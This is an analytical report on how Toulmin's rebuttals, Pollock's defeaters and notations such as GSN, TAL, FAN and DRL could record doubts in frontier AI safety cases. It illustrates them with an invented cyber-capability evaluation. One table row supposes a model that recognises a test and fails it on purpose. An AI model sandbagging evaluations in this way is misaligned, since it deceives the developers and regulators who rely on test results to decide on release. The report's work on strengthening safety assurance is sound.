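# Toulmin's rebuttals and qualifiers in AI safety cases, compared with Goal Structuring Notation

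## Safety cases, Toulmin's model and three kinds of defeater

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and oil platforms. The practice is largely British in origin. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) ties its growth to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Until then, regulators had relied mostly on rules about product design. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that a firm could follow such rules without thinking hard about how its system might hurt people (Buhl, Sett and colleagues,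 *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024).

The developer writes the case, normally before a big decision such as whether to release the system. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and it then goes to whoever decides, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator. Buhl and colleagues say a case must contain an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe. A folder of test reports is not a safety case, because it contains no argument for why those reports are enough.

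### Why AI cases lean on tests

Since 2024 the idea has spread to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has made them a research topic. AI safety cases differ from older ones mainly in their evidence. For an aircraft engine, much of the argument is based on the design, and engineers can explain which hazard each design decision reduces. Testing provides further evidence.

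A learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data, has far less explicit design to cite as evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes modern neural networks as black boxes in which a small change in input can produce a chaotic change in output. Typically no formal theory guarantees their behaviour, so assurance depends on testing them across a wide range of scenarios. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which AI and machine learning do not allow. In the 2025 revision, they add that testing alone cannot support very high levels of confidence. AI developers therefore depend most on testing, which classical assurance treats as insufficient by itself.

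In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a one in ten million chance per year of the system causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. They then argue that the risk is below this threshold using an "inability argument", which holds that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries, and cites evaluations of its dangerous capabilities as evidence. For more capable systems, they expected the argument to rely instead on safeguards or on the system not using the capabilities it has.

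Feakins and colleagues criticise this literature for presenting a system as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at deployment, a justification they say no other safety-critical industry would accept. They want the case to begin with development, including choices about training. The criticism is partly fair, since developers do make such choices and could report them. But a developer who leaves some material out of the training data still needs a test to show how that affected the model's behaviour, so the case would depend less on tests but still need them. *Understanding* (2026) raises the same worry, arguing that safety cases exist to demonstrate and communicate understanding of a system and risk losing their connection to that purpose.

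The claims in an AI safety case also cover far more situations than the tests do. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work with an argument about cyber misuse. It includes the claim that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks "in any realistic setting". The tests behind such a claim cover a finite list of tasks, with particular tools and prompts. A general rule has to justify the inference from those tasks to every realistic setting. If that rule fails, the claim loses its support even if every test result is correct.

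### Toulmin's six parts

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave that rule a place of its own. He objected to sorting every argument into major premise, minor premise and conclusion. Courts draw many more distinctions, since testimony about what happened, a reading of a statute and a plea for exemption from it bear on the verdict in different ways. Toulmin thought arguments in general needed a similarly rich layout, and he built one from an exchange between a person who asserts something and a person who challenges it.

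Suppose someone makes the claim that Harry is a British subject. A challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?", and the answer is that Harry was born in Bermuda. Toulmin called such facts "data" in 1958 and "grounds" in later work. The challenger then asks, "How do you get there?" The answer has to be a general rule that connects facts of this kind to claims of this kind, because any further fact about Harry would raise the same question. This rule is called the warrant, and here it is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject.

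If the challenger also doubts the rule, the answer is the backing, here the statutes on the nationality of people born in British colonies. Backing differs between fields, and a warrant about whales being mammals would rest on a system of classification instead. Because the rule holds only generally, the claim needs a qualifier, a word for how strongly the grounds support it. Harry is *presumably* a British subject. Other warrants justify "necessarily" or "probably". The sixth part, the rebuttal, names exceptional conditions. Harry is presumably British *unless* both his parents were aliens or he has become a naturalised American. In this report, "rebuttal field" means this "unless" entry.

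*The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) draws attention to Toulmin's reason for not treating the absence of an exception as one more ground. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption by itself. The fact that his parents were not aliens is also relevant, but it serves to rule out something that could have upset the presumption. The same distinction applies in AI testing, where a low score on a dangerous task is a ground, while a check that the model was really trying removes an exception.

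Toulmin did not explain what happens to the rest of the argument when an exception turns out to be true. Verheij (2005), in *Evaluating Arguments Based on Toulmin's Scheme*, calls this a major omission. Most of the work on this question has come from philosophers and computer scientists who study defeasible reasoning, in which new information can force someone to withdraw a previously reasonable conclusion.

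### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of an argument. The philosopher John Pollock divided defeaters into two kinds, and illustrated the less obvious kind with an object that looks red. Its appearance is a good though inconclusive reason to believe that it is red. If the observer then learns that red lights are shining on the object, and that such lights can make things look red when they are not, the observer can no longer reasonably infer that it is red. But the lighting is no reason to think that the object is another colour, since red things also look red under red light.

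In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) distinguishes two kinds of defeater for a reason P that creates a presumption in favor of Q without proving it. A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q. An undercutting defeater attacks the connection between P and Q by giving a reason to doubt that P would be true only if Q were true. In the example, P is "it looks red", Q is "it is red", and the red lights are an undercutting defeater.

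A defeater can itself be defeated. In his later essay *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock imagines someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that some are not, which is a rebutting defeater. Then Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts the inference from Herbert's word to the colour of swans, though Simon has offered no opinion about swans, and the original conclusion stands again.

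Doubts about the evidence make up a third kind. In *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, Bex and Prakken describe a formal system that classes an attack on a premise as undermining, separate from attacks on an inference or a conclusion. Pollock thought that his two kinds were enough to describe all defeat, and a doubt about evidence can be treated as a rebutting defeater of whatever earlier step established that evidence. The third category is still useful in a safety case because the repairs differ. A team can rerun the same test to fix a faulty result, but a faulty inference calls for a different test or a narrower claim.

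The table applies the three kinds of defeater to Harry and to an invented AI evaluation, in which a model fails to break into a practice network and its developer claims that the model cannot break into real networks of that type.

| Kind of defeater | Harry, presumably British | The model that failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining: the evidence is wrong | Harry was born in London | A scoring error counted successful break-ins as failures |
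| Undercutting: the evidence is right but does not support the claim | Both of Harry's parents were aliens | The testers withheld tools that a real attacker would supply |
| Rebutting: the claim is false | Official records list Harry as a foreign national | Somebody has already used the model to break into such a network |

An undermining defeater, like an undercutting one, can leave the claim true, since a man born in London may well be British. This matters when a developer answers a reviewer's doubt by saying that nobody has shown the system to be dangerous. That reply, if true, would be relevant to a rebutting defeater, but it doesn't address the doubt about the withheld tools. The reviewer said only that the test gives no reason to think the model safe, not that the model is dangerous. Where a system is presumed unsafe at the start, that doubt blocks the claim until someone answers it.

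### Toulmin's rebuttal is not Pollock's

Pollock and Toulmin use "rebut" in different senses. Pollock's rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, whereas Toulmin's rebuttal is an exceptional condition that need not bear on the truth of the claim. If both of Harry's parents were aliens, the rule about Bermuda would not apply to him, and his birthplace would no longer show that he is British. He might still be British by another route, such as later naturalisation. In Pollock's terms, this rebuttal is an *undercutting* defeater.

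Toulmin's other exception is harder to classify. If Harry has become a naturalised American, his birthplace no longer supports the claim, but his naturalisation may also be a reason to think that he is no longer British. Verheij uses it both ways, as an argument against the claim and as an attack on the connection between birthplace and claim. Toulmin's own wording allows either reading. In one place he says an exception means that the warrant's authority must be "set aside"; in another he describes it as "capable of defeating or rebutting the warranted conclusion". Anyone who wants to compute with the model has to choose a reading, and Bex and Prakken choose undercutting.

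Another difference is that an entry in Toulmin's rebuttal field only gives a condition that would defeat the argument if it were true. The entry about Harry's parents does not assert that the condition holds, and Bex and Prakken assume that a further argument must establish that it does. A filled-in field may therefore contain an exception that somebody has checked and ruled out, or one that nobody has investigated, and the six parts alone do not show which. The six parts also have no place for undermining defeaters. When a challenger disputes the facts, Toulmin moves the dispute to a preliminary argument and resumes the main one afterwards.

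Safety engineers have inherited the confusion over what "rebuttal" means. Hawkins first lists rebuttals among Toulmin's parts, as exceptions to the claim, then defines a rebuttal as a reason for denying the conclusion, and later uses the word for a developer's answer to a challenge. Each use is clear enough in context, but a reader who applies one definition to another passage will misclassify the doubt it describes.

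### Recording a defeater and discovering one

Most safety engineers use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) rather than Toulmin's diagram. A GSN diagram breaks a top-level safety goal into smaller goals until evidence can support each one. The core notation leaves attacks on an inference implicit, but the 2021 dialectic extension lets an author draw them. Whether Toulmin's layout is better depends on which of two things the author wants from a format.

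A format might help in two ways. It might record an undercutting defeater so that a later reader can see which step it attacks and whether anybody has answered it. Working in the format might also lead someone to a defeater they would otherwise have missed. A format could do the first well without doing the second at all. An "unless" box might prompt an engineer to think of exceptions, or the engineer might write down something harmless and move on.

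After a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers". A place to record those dangers would have helped only if it had also prompted someone to look for them.

Hawkins holds that existing notations are sufficient and that the improvement has to come from the process. His method makes developers stop after each level of the argument and search for challenges before continuing. In his worked example, an insulin pump, the search reveals that the hazard log omits a known hazard, patients' allergies to the materials in the pump. Developers can record that finding in GSN, but they made it because the method told them to stop and search. Hawkins invented the example to explain the method, so it cannot show how often a real team would think of the allergy. Barrett and colleagues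 doubt that developers can do the searching alone, because developers have blind spots about their own systems, and recommend using outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws in the reasoning.

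## The case for a separate rebuttal field

A developer might argue that a model cannot break into real networks because it failed on a practice network. This argument relies on a rule about what such failures imply. In Toulmin's format, the developer writes that rule down as the warrant and lists, under "unless", the conditions in which it would not apply. These conditions are undercutting defeaters. The best argument for the format is that it requires such a list for every step in the case. Doubts about an inference then appear beside the rule they threaten, and the person relying on the rule has to write them down.

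Even when a statute is valid, a judge must ask whether special facts make the case an exception to it, and Toulmin concluded that exceptions "need to be given separate places in our layout". An author who instead adds "Harry's parents were not aliens" to the grounds must establish it before claiming anything. Writing exceptions into the warrant makes the rule longer with each new one.

*Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, a reference entry on the model, objects to hedging a claim with "presumably" and leaving the reader to guess why. It describes the qualifier as "the trace of substantial Rebuttals", whereas a careless author would use it to soften the claim in case things turn out badly. On this view, a reader who sees "presumably" can look in the rebuttal field for what justifies it. If the field is empty, either the hedge has no content or the author has left something out.

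All of this assumes that people can find the warrant in an ordinary argument. Van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Kruiger said in 1984 that data and warrants are impossible to tell apart in practice. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, tested this on 50 arguments drawn at random from the English-language monographs in a university library, and had no difficulty picking out the warrant in 49 of them. He was the only judge and was defending Toulmin, so the result is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, but van Eemeren and his colleagues had offered only an invented example.

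Hitchcock also found that one argument usually has several possible warrants, some broader than others. The choice of warrant affects which exceptions belong in the rebuttal field. For example, "A model that fails on this practice network cannot break into networks built the same way" has fewer exceptions than "a model that fails on this practice network cannot break into company networks". An author who writes the warrant down has to choose one.

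### Which doubts belong in the field

Toulmin's 1958 wording is ambiguous, and Verheij (2005) finds in it three things that an exception might defeat: the conclusion, the general authority of the warrant, and the warrant's application to the case at hand.

Toulmin was clearer in *An Introduction to Reasoning*, a textbook he wrote with Richard Rieke and Allan Janik. Bex and Prakken quote a passage from the 1984 edition in which an exceptional condition would "undercut" the inference by withdrawing the warrant's authority for it. Discovering such special circumstances spoils an argument that would normally have been sound. The textbook's account is very close to Pollock's definition and uses the same word. Bex and Prakken admit that in several of Toulmin's examples the exception also supports the opposite conclusion. Because this does not hold in general, they treat an exception only as making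 the warrant inapplicable.

Reed and Rowe (2005) had come to a similar view by elimination in *Toulmin Diagrams in Theory & Practice*. Their program Araucaria had to convert Toulmin diagrams into ordinary box-and-arrow diagrams, so they had to decide where a rebuttal's arrow should point. They first tried having it contradict the claim, but "unless" introduces an exception rather than a denial. It couldn't contradict the warrant either, because the nationality of Harry's parents doesn't refute a general rule about people born in Bermuda. They also considered treating the rebuttal as support for the opposite claim, but that separated it from the reasoning that led to the conclusion, and it failed on Pollock's example, where red lighting is no evidence that an object isn't red. They finally added an unstated premise that the exception does not hold, and had the rebuttal contradict that premise.

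If the rebuttal field in a safety case were for reasons to think the claim false, a developer who had never seen the model break into a real network could leave it blank. On the undercutting reading, the developer still has to write "unless the testers withheld tools that a real attacker would supply", because that condition would undermine the inference whether or not the model is dangerous.

### Toulmin Argumentation Logic

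Bex and Prakken turn this reading into a formal system, Toulmin Argumentation Logic (TAL). An argument in TAL has grounds, a qualifier, a claim, a warrant, a backing and, where the step is defeasible, a rebuttal introduced by "except when". The claim of one argument can be a ground of the next, and a whole argument can take the place of a backing, with the warrant as its claim.

They then show how to write a warrant as a rule:

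**w: G1, …, Gn, Backed(w), ~R ⇒ C**

- **w** is the warrant's name, which lets other parts of the argument refer to it.
- **G1, …, Gn** are the grounds. The rule needs all of them.
- **Backed(w)** means that the warrant is valid as a general rule. The author earns it with a separate small argument from the backing B, written B ⇒ Backed(w).
- **~R** means that nobody has established the exception R. The sign "~" is weaker than "not". In an example that Verheij takes from work on legal reasoning, a person has legal capacity unless someone can show that he is a minor. With "~", a lack of proof that he is a minor is enough. With an ordinary "not", someone would have to prove that he is an adult.
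- **⇒** marks a defeasible step, which creates a presumption in favour of **C**, the claim. A plain arrow, →, marks a strict step, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion.

Backed(w) and ~R are separate because a rule can be valid in general but not apply to a particular case. For example, a statute remains valid even when a particular defendant is exempt from it.

Bex and Prakken illustrate the rule with another of Toulmin's characters, Petersen, who is a Swede. The warrant is that Swedes are almost certainly not Roman Catholics, so Petersen is almost certainly not one, unless he was born in a Roman Catholic country. A second argument supports the warrant by citing a sample in which fewer than 2% of people were Roman Catholics, and its exception is that the sample was biased.

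The claim about Petersen stands at first because ~R is an assumption, and an assumption holds until someone argues against it. A remark that Petersen *might* have been born in Spain changes nothing, because in TAL only an argument can attack another argument, and an argument needs grounds. If someone then produces a Spanish birth certificate, there is an argument for R, so ~R fails, the rule no longer applies, and the conclusion loses its support. The original argument does not attack the new one in return, because being Swedish is no evidence about where Petersen was born.

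If the argument from the certificate lists forgery as an exception, and someone else shows that the certificate is forged, that argument is defeated and the original conclusion is restored. Bex and Prakken settle such cases with Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory, which depends only on which arguments attack which. In its most cautious version, the reader accepts every unattacked argument, then every argument whose attackers have all been defeated by arguments already accepted, and repeats the second step until no more arguments can be added.

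An argument that the sample was biased would do more damage. It would remove Backed(w), so nobody could use the warrant about Swedes for Petersen or for anyone else. Similarly, in a safety case, a developer can repair a fault in one test by rerunning it properly, but a discovery that the whole type of test predicts badly affects every claim that rests on the same rule. A format that gives the rule its own entry makes those claims easy to find.

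Bex and Prakken translate TAL into ASPIC+, an established framework for arguments built from strict and defeasible rules. They prove that one TAL argument attacks another exactly when its translation attacks the other's translation. They do this by induction, showing that the result holds for a one-step argument and that adding a step preserves it. An argument therefore has the same status, accepted or not, before and after translation, under any of the methods Dung defined for settling conflicts.

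This makes Toulmin's layout precise enough for a computer to evaluate, and it lets TAL users draw on existing results about ASPIC+. It offers no evidence that a given warrant is sound or that its author thought of the right exceptions. It also doesn't show that Toulmin meant undercutting, since Bex and Prakken adopted that reading before their proof.

### What the logic cannot record

ASPIC+ allows attacks on premises, inferences and conclusions. TAL allows much less, because Bex and Prakken included only the attacks that Toulmin discusses. They treat grounds and backings as premises that cannot be attacked, so TAL has no separate place for undermining defeaters. For example, if a scoring error counted successful break-ins as failures, a reviewer could not directly report the error in TAL.

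The author can partly work around this by making the disputed ground the claim of an earlier step. For example, the author could argue that the logs contain no successful break-in, so the model failed, unless the scoring script misread the logs. The scoring error is then an exception to the earlier step. But the logs are now a ground that nobody can attack, and the author has to foresee the dispute to add the step.

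TAL handles rebutting defeaters no better, because it cannot mark two claims as opposites. An argument that somebody has already used the model to break into a real network therefore does not conflict in TAL with an argument that the model cannot do this.

The definition of attack imposes a further restriction, which may be the most serious one for safety. One argument attacks another only if its claim is the exception that the other argument lists. A reviewer who discovers an exception the developer never thought of cannot use it until someone changes the developer's entry. Toulmin's own diagram leaves the list of exceptions open, since his list for Harry ends in dots. Verheij noticed the same contrast between Toulmin's open list and the fixed list in default logic, an earlier formalism whose rules resemble TAL's warrants. A safety case needs an open list because the most important doubts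 are often ones the developer missed.

TAL also drops most of the distinctions between qualifiers. The 1984 textbook lists twelve, from "necessarily" to "or so it seems". In TAL, "necessarily" and "certainly" mark a deductive step, which has no rebuttal, and the other ten all mark a defeasible step. "Very likely" and "maybe" therefore have the same effect, and an exception removes either all of a claim's support or none of it. Bex and Prakken leave the link between qualifiers and argument strength to future work.

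Verheij's reconstruction, published two decades earlier, fixes much of this, but not the qualifier, which he treats as part of the claim's wording. He writes the warrant's role as a nested conditional: if the warrant W holds, then if the data D hold, the claim C follows. This gives five statements that someone could dispute. The examples about Harry are his, and those about the model continue the invented evaluation.

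| What the attack targets | Harry, presumably British | The model that failed the test | Does Toulmin mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | He was born in London | A scoring error hid successful break-ins | No |
| The claim | He has become a naturalised American | Somebody has already used the model to break into such a network | Yes |
| The warrant in general | People born in Bermuda are normally French | Results on practice networks rarely predict results on real ones | Yes |
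| The link between these data and this claim | He has become a naturalised American | The model recognised the test and failed on purpose | No |
| The warrant's application to this case | Both his parents were aliens | The testers withheld tools that a real attacker would supply | Yes |

Naturalisation appears twice because Verheij uses it both ways. The last two rows also differ only slightly. In 2005 he identified Pollock's undercutting defeater with an attack on the link between data and claim, and in 2009 with an attack on the warrant's application. A reviewer can treat these as one kind with little loss, since either leaves the claim without support from those data. The row for the warrant is worth keeping separate because a bad warrant affects every argument that uses it.

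Verheij's system also gives a statement one of three statuses: justified, defeated or unevaluated. If Harry's parents were aliens and nothing else bears on the matter, the claim that he is British becomes unevaluated, because no reason remains for or against it. Only a reason against the claim itself makes it defeated. A safety case needs both statuses, because finding that a test no longer supports a claim calls for a different decision than finding that the claim is false.

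Verheij also treats the claim that R defeats a step as a statement in its own right, so someone can ask for reasons to believe it or argue against it. A developer could then concede that the testers withheld some tools but argue that those tools would have made no difference. TAL doesn't allow that reply. The step fails once a reviewer has an unanswered argument for a listed exception, and the developer's only other option is to rewrite the entry. Verheij's version is better suited to a dispute between a developer and a reviewer because neither side controls what counts as an exception. However, it requires someone to write out connections that Toulmin's diagram leaves to the reader, which would be a lot of writing in a large safety case.

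### A safety-case notation with an "unless" block

Safety engineers do have a notation with a place for exceptions, the Friendly Argument Notation (FAN). Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center designed it mainly for safety and assurance cases. Authors write it as structured text, without diagrams or special software. *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)* (Holloway, 2023) sets out the current rules with more than fifty examples. Under these rules, each argument consists of blocks that begin with fixed phrases.

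An argument opens with "believing", followed by a single conclusion. Next comes "is justified by applying" and a statement of the reasoning, then "to these premises" and one or more premises. Two further blocks are optional. One begins with "with" and defines terms or points to documents. The other begins with "unless" and lists one or more defeaters. Harry's case would look like this:

```
believing
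    Harry is a British subject
is justified by applying
    the rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British
to these premises
    Harry was born in Bermuda
unless
    both of his parents were aliens
    he has become a naturalised American
```

The premises correspond to Toulmin's grounds and the reasoning to his warrant. There is no block for backing, so to defend the rule about Bermuda, an author writes a second argument with that rule as its conclusion.

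The qualifier has no block either. Instead, the author writes "is required by" if true premises would guarantee the conclusion, and "is justified by" if they might not. TAL makes the same two-way split, which leaves an author no standard way to mark one justified conclusion as much firmer than another.

Holloway defines a defeater as any statement that may cause the audience not to believe the conclusion, which is broader than Toulmin's exceptions. In one of his examples, Tim meets the legal requirements for driving because he has a licence, unless the licence is a fake. This is a doubt about the evidence, so the "unless" block can hold the undermining defeaters that TAL leaves out. But the block does not show whether an entry threatens a premise, the inference or the conclusion, so a reader of a long list has to work this out before knowing how to repair the argument.

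FAN also does not meet the demand that every step state its exceptions, because its "unless" block is optional. The statement of reasoning has been optional too since 2023, so an author may write "is justified by these premises" and go straight to the premises. Holloway made that change to give authors more freedom, but it lets them leave out the warrant, which is what an undercutting defeater attacks. A reviewer can still write "unless the testers withheld tools", but without a stated rule to compare it against, nobody can see what else the inference depends on.

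Evidence that the notation helps is thin. When Holloway introduced it in *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)* (2020), he wrote that only time and use would show how beneficial its differences from existing notations were. Three years later he knew of at least five organisations using FAN internally, but he could not cite their work because it is proprietary. He also pointed to published projects, including an academic one he had no part in, and reported that nobody had found a deficiency serious enough to force a change. This shows that engineers are willing to write arguments with an "unless" block available to them, but not how often they fill it in or whether the arguments are better when they do.

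### Whether anyone checked the exceptions

An entry under "unless" looks the same whether or not anyone has checked it. TAL also treats checked and unchecked entries alike, because the claim stands until somebody argues for the rebuttal, R. That default fits poorly with a safety case, which starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. Other methods withhold the claim until someone has dealt with the doubt.

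One defence of Toulmin's default is that nobody can rule out every exception. Hitchcock (2005), in *Good Reasoning on the Toulmin Model*, observes that a warrant may have indefinitely many exceptions, and that having to disprove each one would paralyse reasoning. In his view, the reasoner need not prove that no exception applies, but must be *justified in assuming* it. To be justified, the reasoner must know of no exception in the case at hand, and must check for any exception that would have serious consequences and is fairly easy to check for. The reasoner may then draw the conclusion, while staying alert for new information.

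Hitchcock thinks a person should put more effort into checking for an exception when its consequences would be worse. His example is a driver at a light that has just turned green. It is generally safe to go, except when another car is running the red light on the cross street. Looking each way takes almost no effort and a collision could be fatal, so a careful driver looks.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the format demands too little. In frontier AI, where the harm might be catastrophic, Hitchcock's rule requires a lot of checking, and a developer who wrote down an easily tested exception but never tested it would not be justified in drawing the conclusion. But this doesn't meet the objection, which was about what the reader can see rather than what the developer ought to do. Hitchcock himself separates the two, saying that justified grounds and a justified warrant belong to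 the parts of the reasoning, whereas being justified in assuming there are no exceptions belongs to the activity of reasoning, which Toulmin's layout does not record.

Another of Holloway's examples shows one way to make the check visible. An author argues that Sam is eligible to run for President, citing Sam's age, birthplace and residence. A constitutional expert reviews the argument and adds an "unless" block, because anyone who has already won two presidential elections is ineligible. She then suggests two new premises, that Sam has never been President and that nobody has disqualified Sam from federal office. The second addresses a defeater that no one had written down. The author labels every premise as a reminder that each now needs its own argument.

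Turning an exception into a premise means that someone has to support it, which answers the objection. But it also loses Toulmin's distinction between facts that support the claim and facts that only rule out an exception, because both now appear in one list. The finished version also has no "unless" block. If the author hasn't kept the earlier drafts, a later reader can see the premise that Sam has never been President, but not that a reviewer once thought the argument failed without it.

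Another problem is that FAN requires every "unless" block to contain at least one defeater. An author who searched hard and found none therefore has nothing to enter, and the argument looks the same as one whose author never searched.

A safety case could avoid these losses by keeping the exceptions as rebuttals, as Toulmin did, and recording how somebody checked each one, what they found, and whether the doubt is still open. The entry about withheld tools might read "open: nobody has compared the test tools with those real attackers use". That is more useful to the person deciding whether to release the model than a bare "unless" or a new premise stating that the tools were adequate. But this record would be a seventh part of the layout, and neither Toulmin's layout nor FAN has a standard place for it.

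## What design rationale systems did with Toulmin's model

A design rationale system is a tool or notation that records why designers chose one option over others. Designers have had software for recording arguments since the 1980s. Stumpf (1997), in *Argumentation-based Design Rationale*, compares the three systems that had received most attention, IBIS, QOC and DRL, and notes that all three were presented as related to Toulmin's model. Stumpf found that they had adopted the model only loosely, and none of them has a box labelled "warrant" or "unless". Stumpf argues that the adoption was loose because Toulmin described the parts of one argument, whereas designers have to manage many connected arguments that change over time. These systems are therefore weak evidence that Toulmin's fields work in practice.

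### One window in three notations

Stumpf's example comes from notes that Fred Brooks kept while building a beach house in the 1970s. To catch the sea breeze, Brooks chose casement windows, which swing open on hinges, because they have a large opening and scoop in the wind. He later found that salt spray corrodes the steel mechanisms that open them. The breeze also varied so much that the size of the opening turned out to be irrelevant.

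The corrosion is a reason against the windows. The variable breeze is an undercutting defeater, because the windows still open wide, but that is no longer a reason to choose them.

Kunz and Rittel introduced IBIS (Issue-Based Information System) in 1970 for planning and policy problems. It has issues (questions to settle), positions (possible answers), and arguments for or against a position. For example, if the issue is how to keep the house open to the breeze, one position is "use casement windows", and one argument for it is that they give a large opening. Conklin and Begeman's program gIBIS (1988) let users draw such discussions as a network with nine types of link.

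However, users could not comment on the links. Lee (1990) points out in *Sibyl* that a gIBIS user could not accept A and B while denying that A supports B. Brooks needed to make that kind of denial about his windows. Stumpf's IBIS diagram instead adds a new issue, "How to deal with variable strength of breeze?" The diagram shows that the breeze raised a question, but not that it removed a reason for the windows.

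QOC (Questions, Options, Criteria), which MacLean and colleagues published in 1991, gets closer. The question and the option are nearly the same as in IBIS, but the large opening becomes a criterion. A positive or negative link, called an assessment, shows how well the option meets the criterion, and designers can give arguments about that assessment. Someone who doubted that casement windows open wide could therefore object to the link. But Brooks later doubted that the criterion mattered at all. Stumpf adds a note recording this doubt, but QOC has no link between the criterion and the breeze that the note could rebut.

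DRL removes this limit. In the original paper, Lee (1989), in *Decision Representation Language (DRL) and Its Support Environment*, makes every link a claim, so users can support, deny, qualify or question it. Brooks's reasoning would look like this:

1. The designer enters the alternative "use casement windows" and the goal "increase airflow through the house".
2. A "facilitates" link joins them. This link is the claim that the windows would increase the airflow.
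3. The claim "casement windows have a large opening" supports the claim in step 2. This "supports" link is also a claim, namely that a large opening is a reason to expect more airflow.
4. The claim "the breeze varies too much for the opening to matter" denies the "supports" link.

The fact about the opening remains, and the windows might still increase the airflow for another reason. Someone who thought Brooks had mismeasured the opening would deny the claim in step 3, while someone with evidence that the windows let in no more air would deny the "facilitates" link. DRL could therefore distinguish undermining, undercutting and rebutting defeaters by their targets, although Lee called them all denials.

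The table shows which elements of each notation correspond to Toulmin's parts. It lists the arguments in IBIS as grounds, though Stumpf likens them to warrants, because an argument such as "the windows have a large opening" is a fact about the case.

| Toulmin's part | IBIS | QOC | DRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Position | Option | Any claim, including a link |
| Grounds | Argument | Assessment of the option | Supporting claim |
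| Warrant | None | Criterion, roughly | "Supports" link |
| Backing | None | None; arguments back the assessment instead | Claim that supports the link |
| Qualifier | None | Strength of the assessment, roughly | Plausibility rating |
| Rebuttal | None; users add an issue or an opposing position | None | Denial of a link, or a condition on it |
| Can an objection point at a link? | No | Only at an assessment | Yes |

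Stumpf judged that, of the three, DRL looks least like Toulmin's scheme. But it is the only one that can perform the functions of all six parts, because its links are claims and it therefore doesn't need separate boxes for warrants and rebuttals.

### Lee's case against the fields

Lee rejected Toulmin's fields. Suppose someone argues that a team should write a program in Lisp because Lisp provides high-level features. Lee asked why the statement about features is a datum rather than a claim, since people could dispute it too. If that depends on the context, fixed fields cause trouble. In Lee's reading, Toulmin's model lets people qualify or rebut only the claim, so a person who disagrees with the datum or the warrant has nowhere to say so.

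This is a good objection to a form with six fixed boxes, but a weaker one to Toulmin's own model, because he allowed a dispute about data to become a preliminary argument with its own claim.

Lee's complaint about the qualifier is harder to answer. A word such as "presumably" does not show whether the doubt comes from an uncertain situation, weak data or a weak connection between the data and the claim. In DRL, every claim has a plausibility rating, including the claims that serve as links, so weak data and a weak connection get separate ratings. Lee had not decided how to combine the ratings, and thought people could do it themselves if necessary.

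Lee also gave "provided that Lisp is not a disaster on other accounts" as an example of a qualifier. In Toulmin's terms this is an exception and belongs in the rebuttal field. Lee mixed up these fields while comparing the two models in detail, so engineers filling in a form probably would too.

SIBYL, the program Lee built around DRL, could also show unfinished work. Its main screen was a table of alternatives against goals. Each cell held a rating such as high, medium or low, or was marked "unevaluated" or "unresolved". "Unresolved" meant that people had to settle some issue before anyone could give a rating. An unchecked "unless" entry could carry the same mark.

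Stumpf found a serious flaw in DRL: its links between alternatives and goals are only positive. Denying that casement windows facilitate low maintenance could mean either that they have no effect on maintenance or that they make it worse. A safety case has to distinguish these two meanings for the same reason that Verheij distinguishes an unevaluated claim from a defeated one.

### Software that kept Toulmin's layout

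At least one program used Toulmin's layout directly. NoteCards, a Xerox system, let people write notes on electronic cards and link them. *NCToulminCard* (Irish, 1988) describes an add-on that arranged five cards as a datum, a claim, a warrant, a backing and a rebuttal, but included no qualifier.

Toulmin's diagram attaches the rebuttal ("unless") to the qualifier, which stands between the data and the claim. Irish's program attached it to the claim, and the documentation defines a rebuttal as "a counterclaim stating an exception". A doubt about the inference would therefore look like a reason to think the claim is false.

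The program also required a card for every part. If the user cancelled at any of the five prompts, the program abandoned the whole argument. Every finished argument therefore had a rebuttal card, but the documentation describes no check on what the card contained.

Alexander, in *A Practical Way for Projects to Visualize Design Rationale*, applied Toulmin's model to a transport agency's plans for a rapid transit route and ran into the problem Lee had described. The statement "Route should be as direct as possible" was the conclusion of one line of reasoning, the warrant for another and the rebuttal of a third. Alexander concluded that giving each statement a fixed type was misguided. He called every statement an "assumption" and used arrows to show which assumptions supported or weakened others.

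That makes the diagrams easier to draw, but his arrows connect only assumptions. A doubt about an inference has to be drawn as an arrow that weakens the conclusion, so it looks the same as evidence that the conclusion is false. Lee had a similar complaint but kept the distinction by letting an objection point at a link.

Alexander did add a useful idea, the "signpost", which he took from Dewar. A signpost names an event in the outside world that would make an assumption false, so that the project team can watch for it and reconsider if it happens. Toulmin's exceptions concern whether a condition holds, while a signpost covers one that does not hold yet. In an AI safety case, a signpost might be the release of a new hacking tool that the testers did not have.

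### The effort of recording reasons

A notation that can record an undercutting defeater is useful only if people record one. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues) describes attempts to use IBIS at the United Nations, the West German parliament and other public bodies from 1970 to 1980. Most of the projects had good funding, but none got past the pilot stage.

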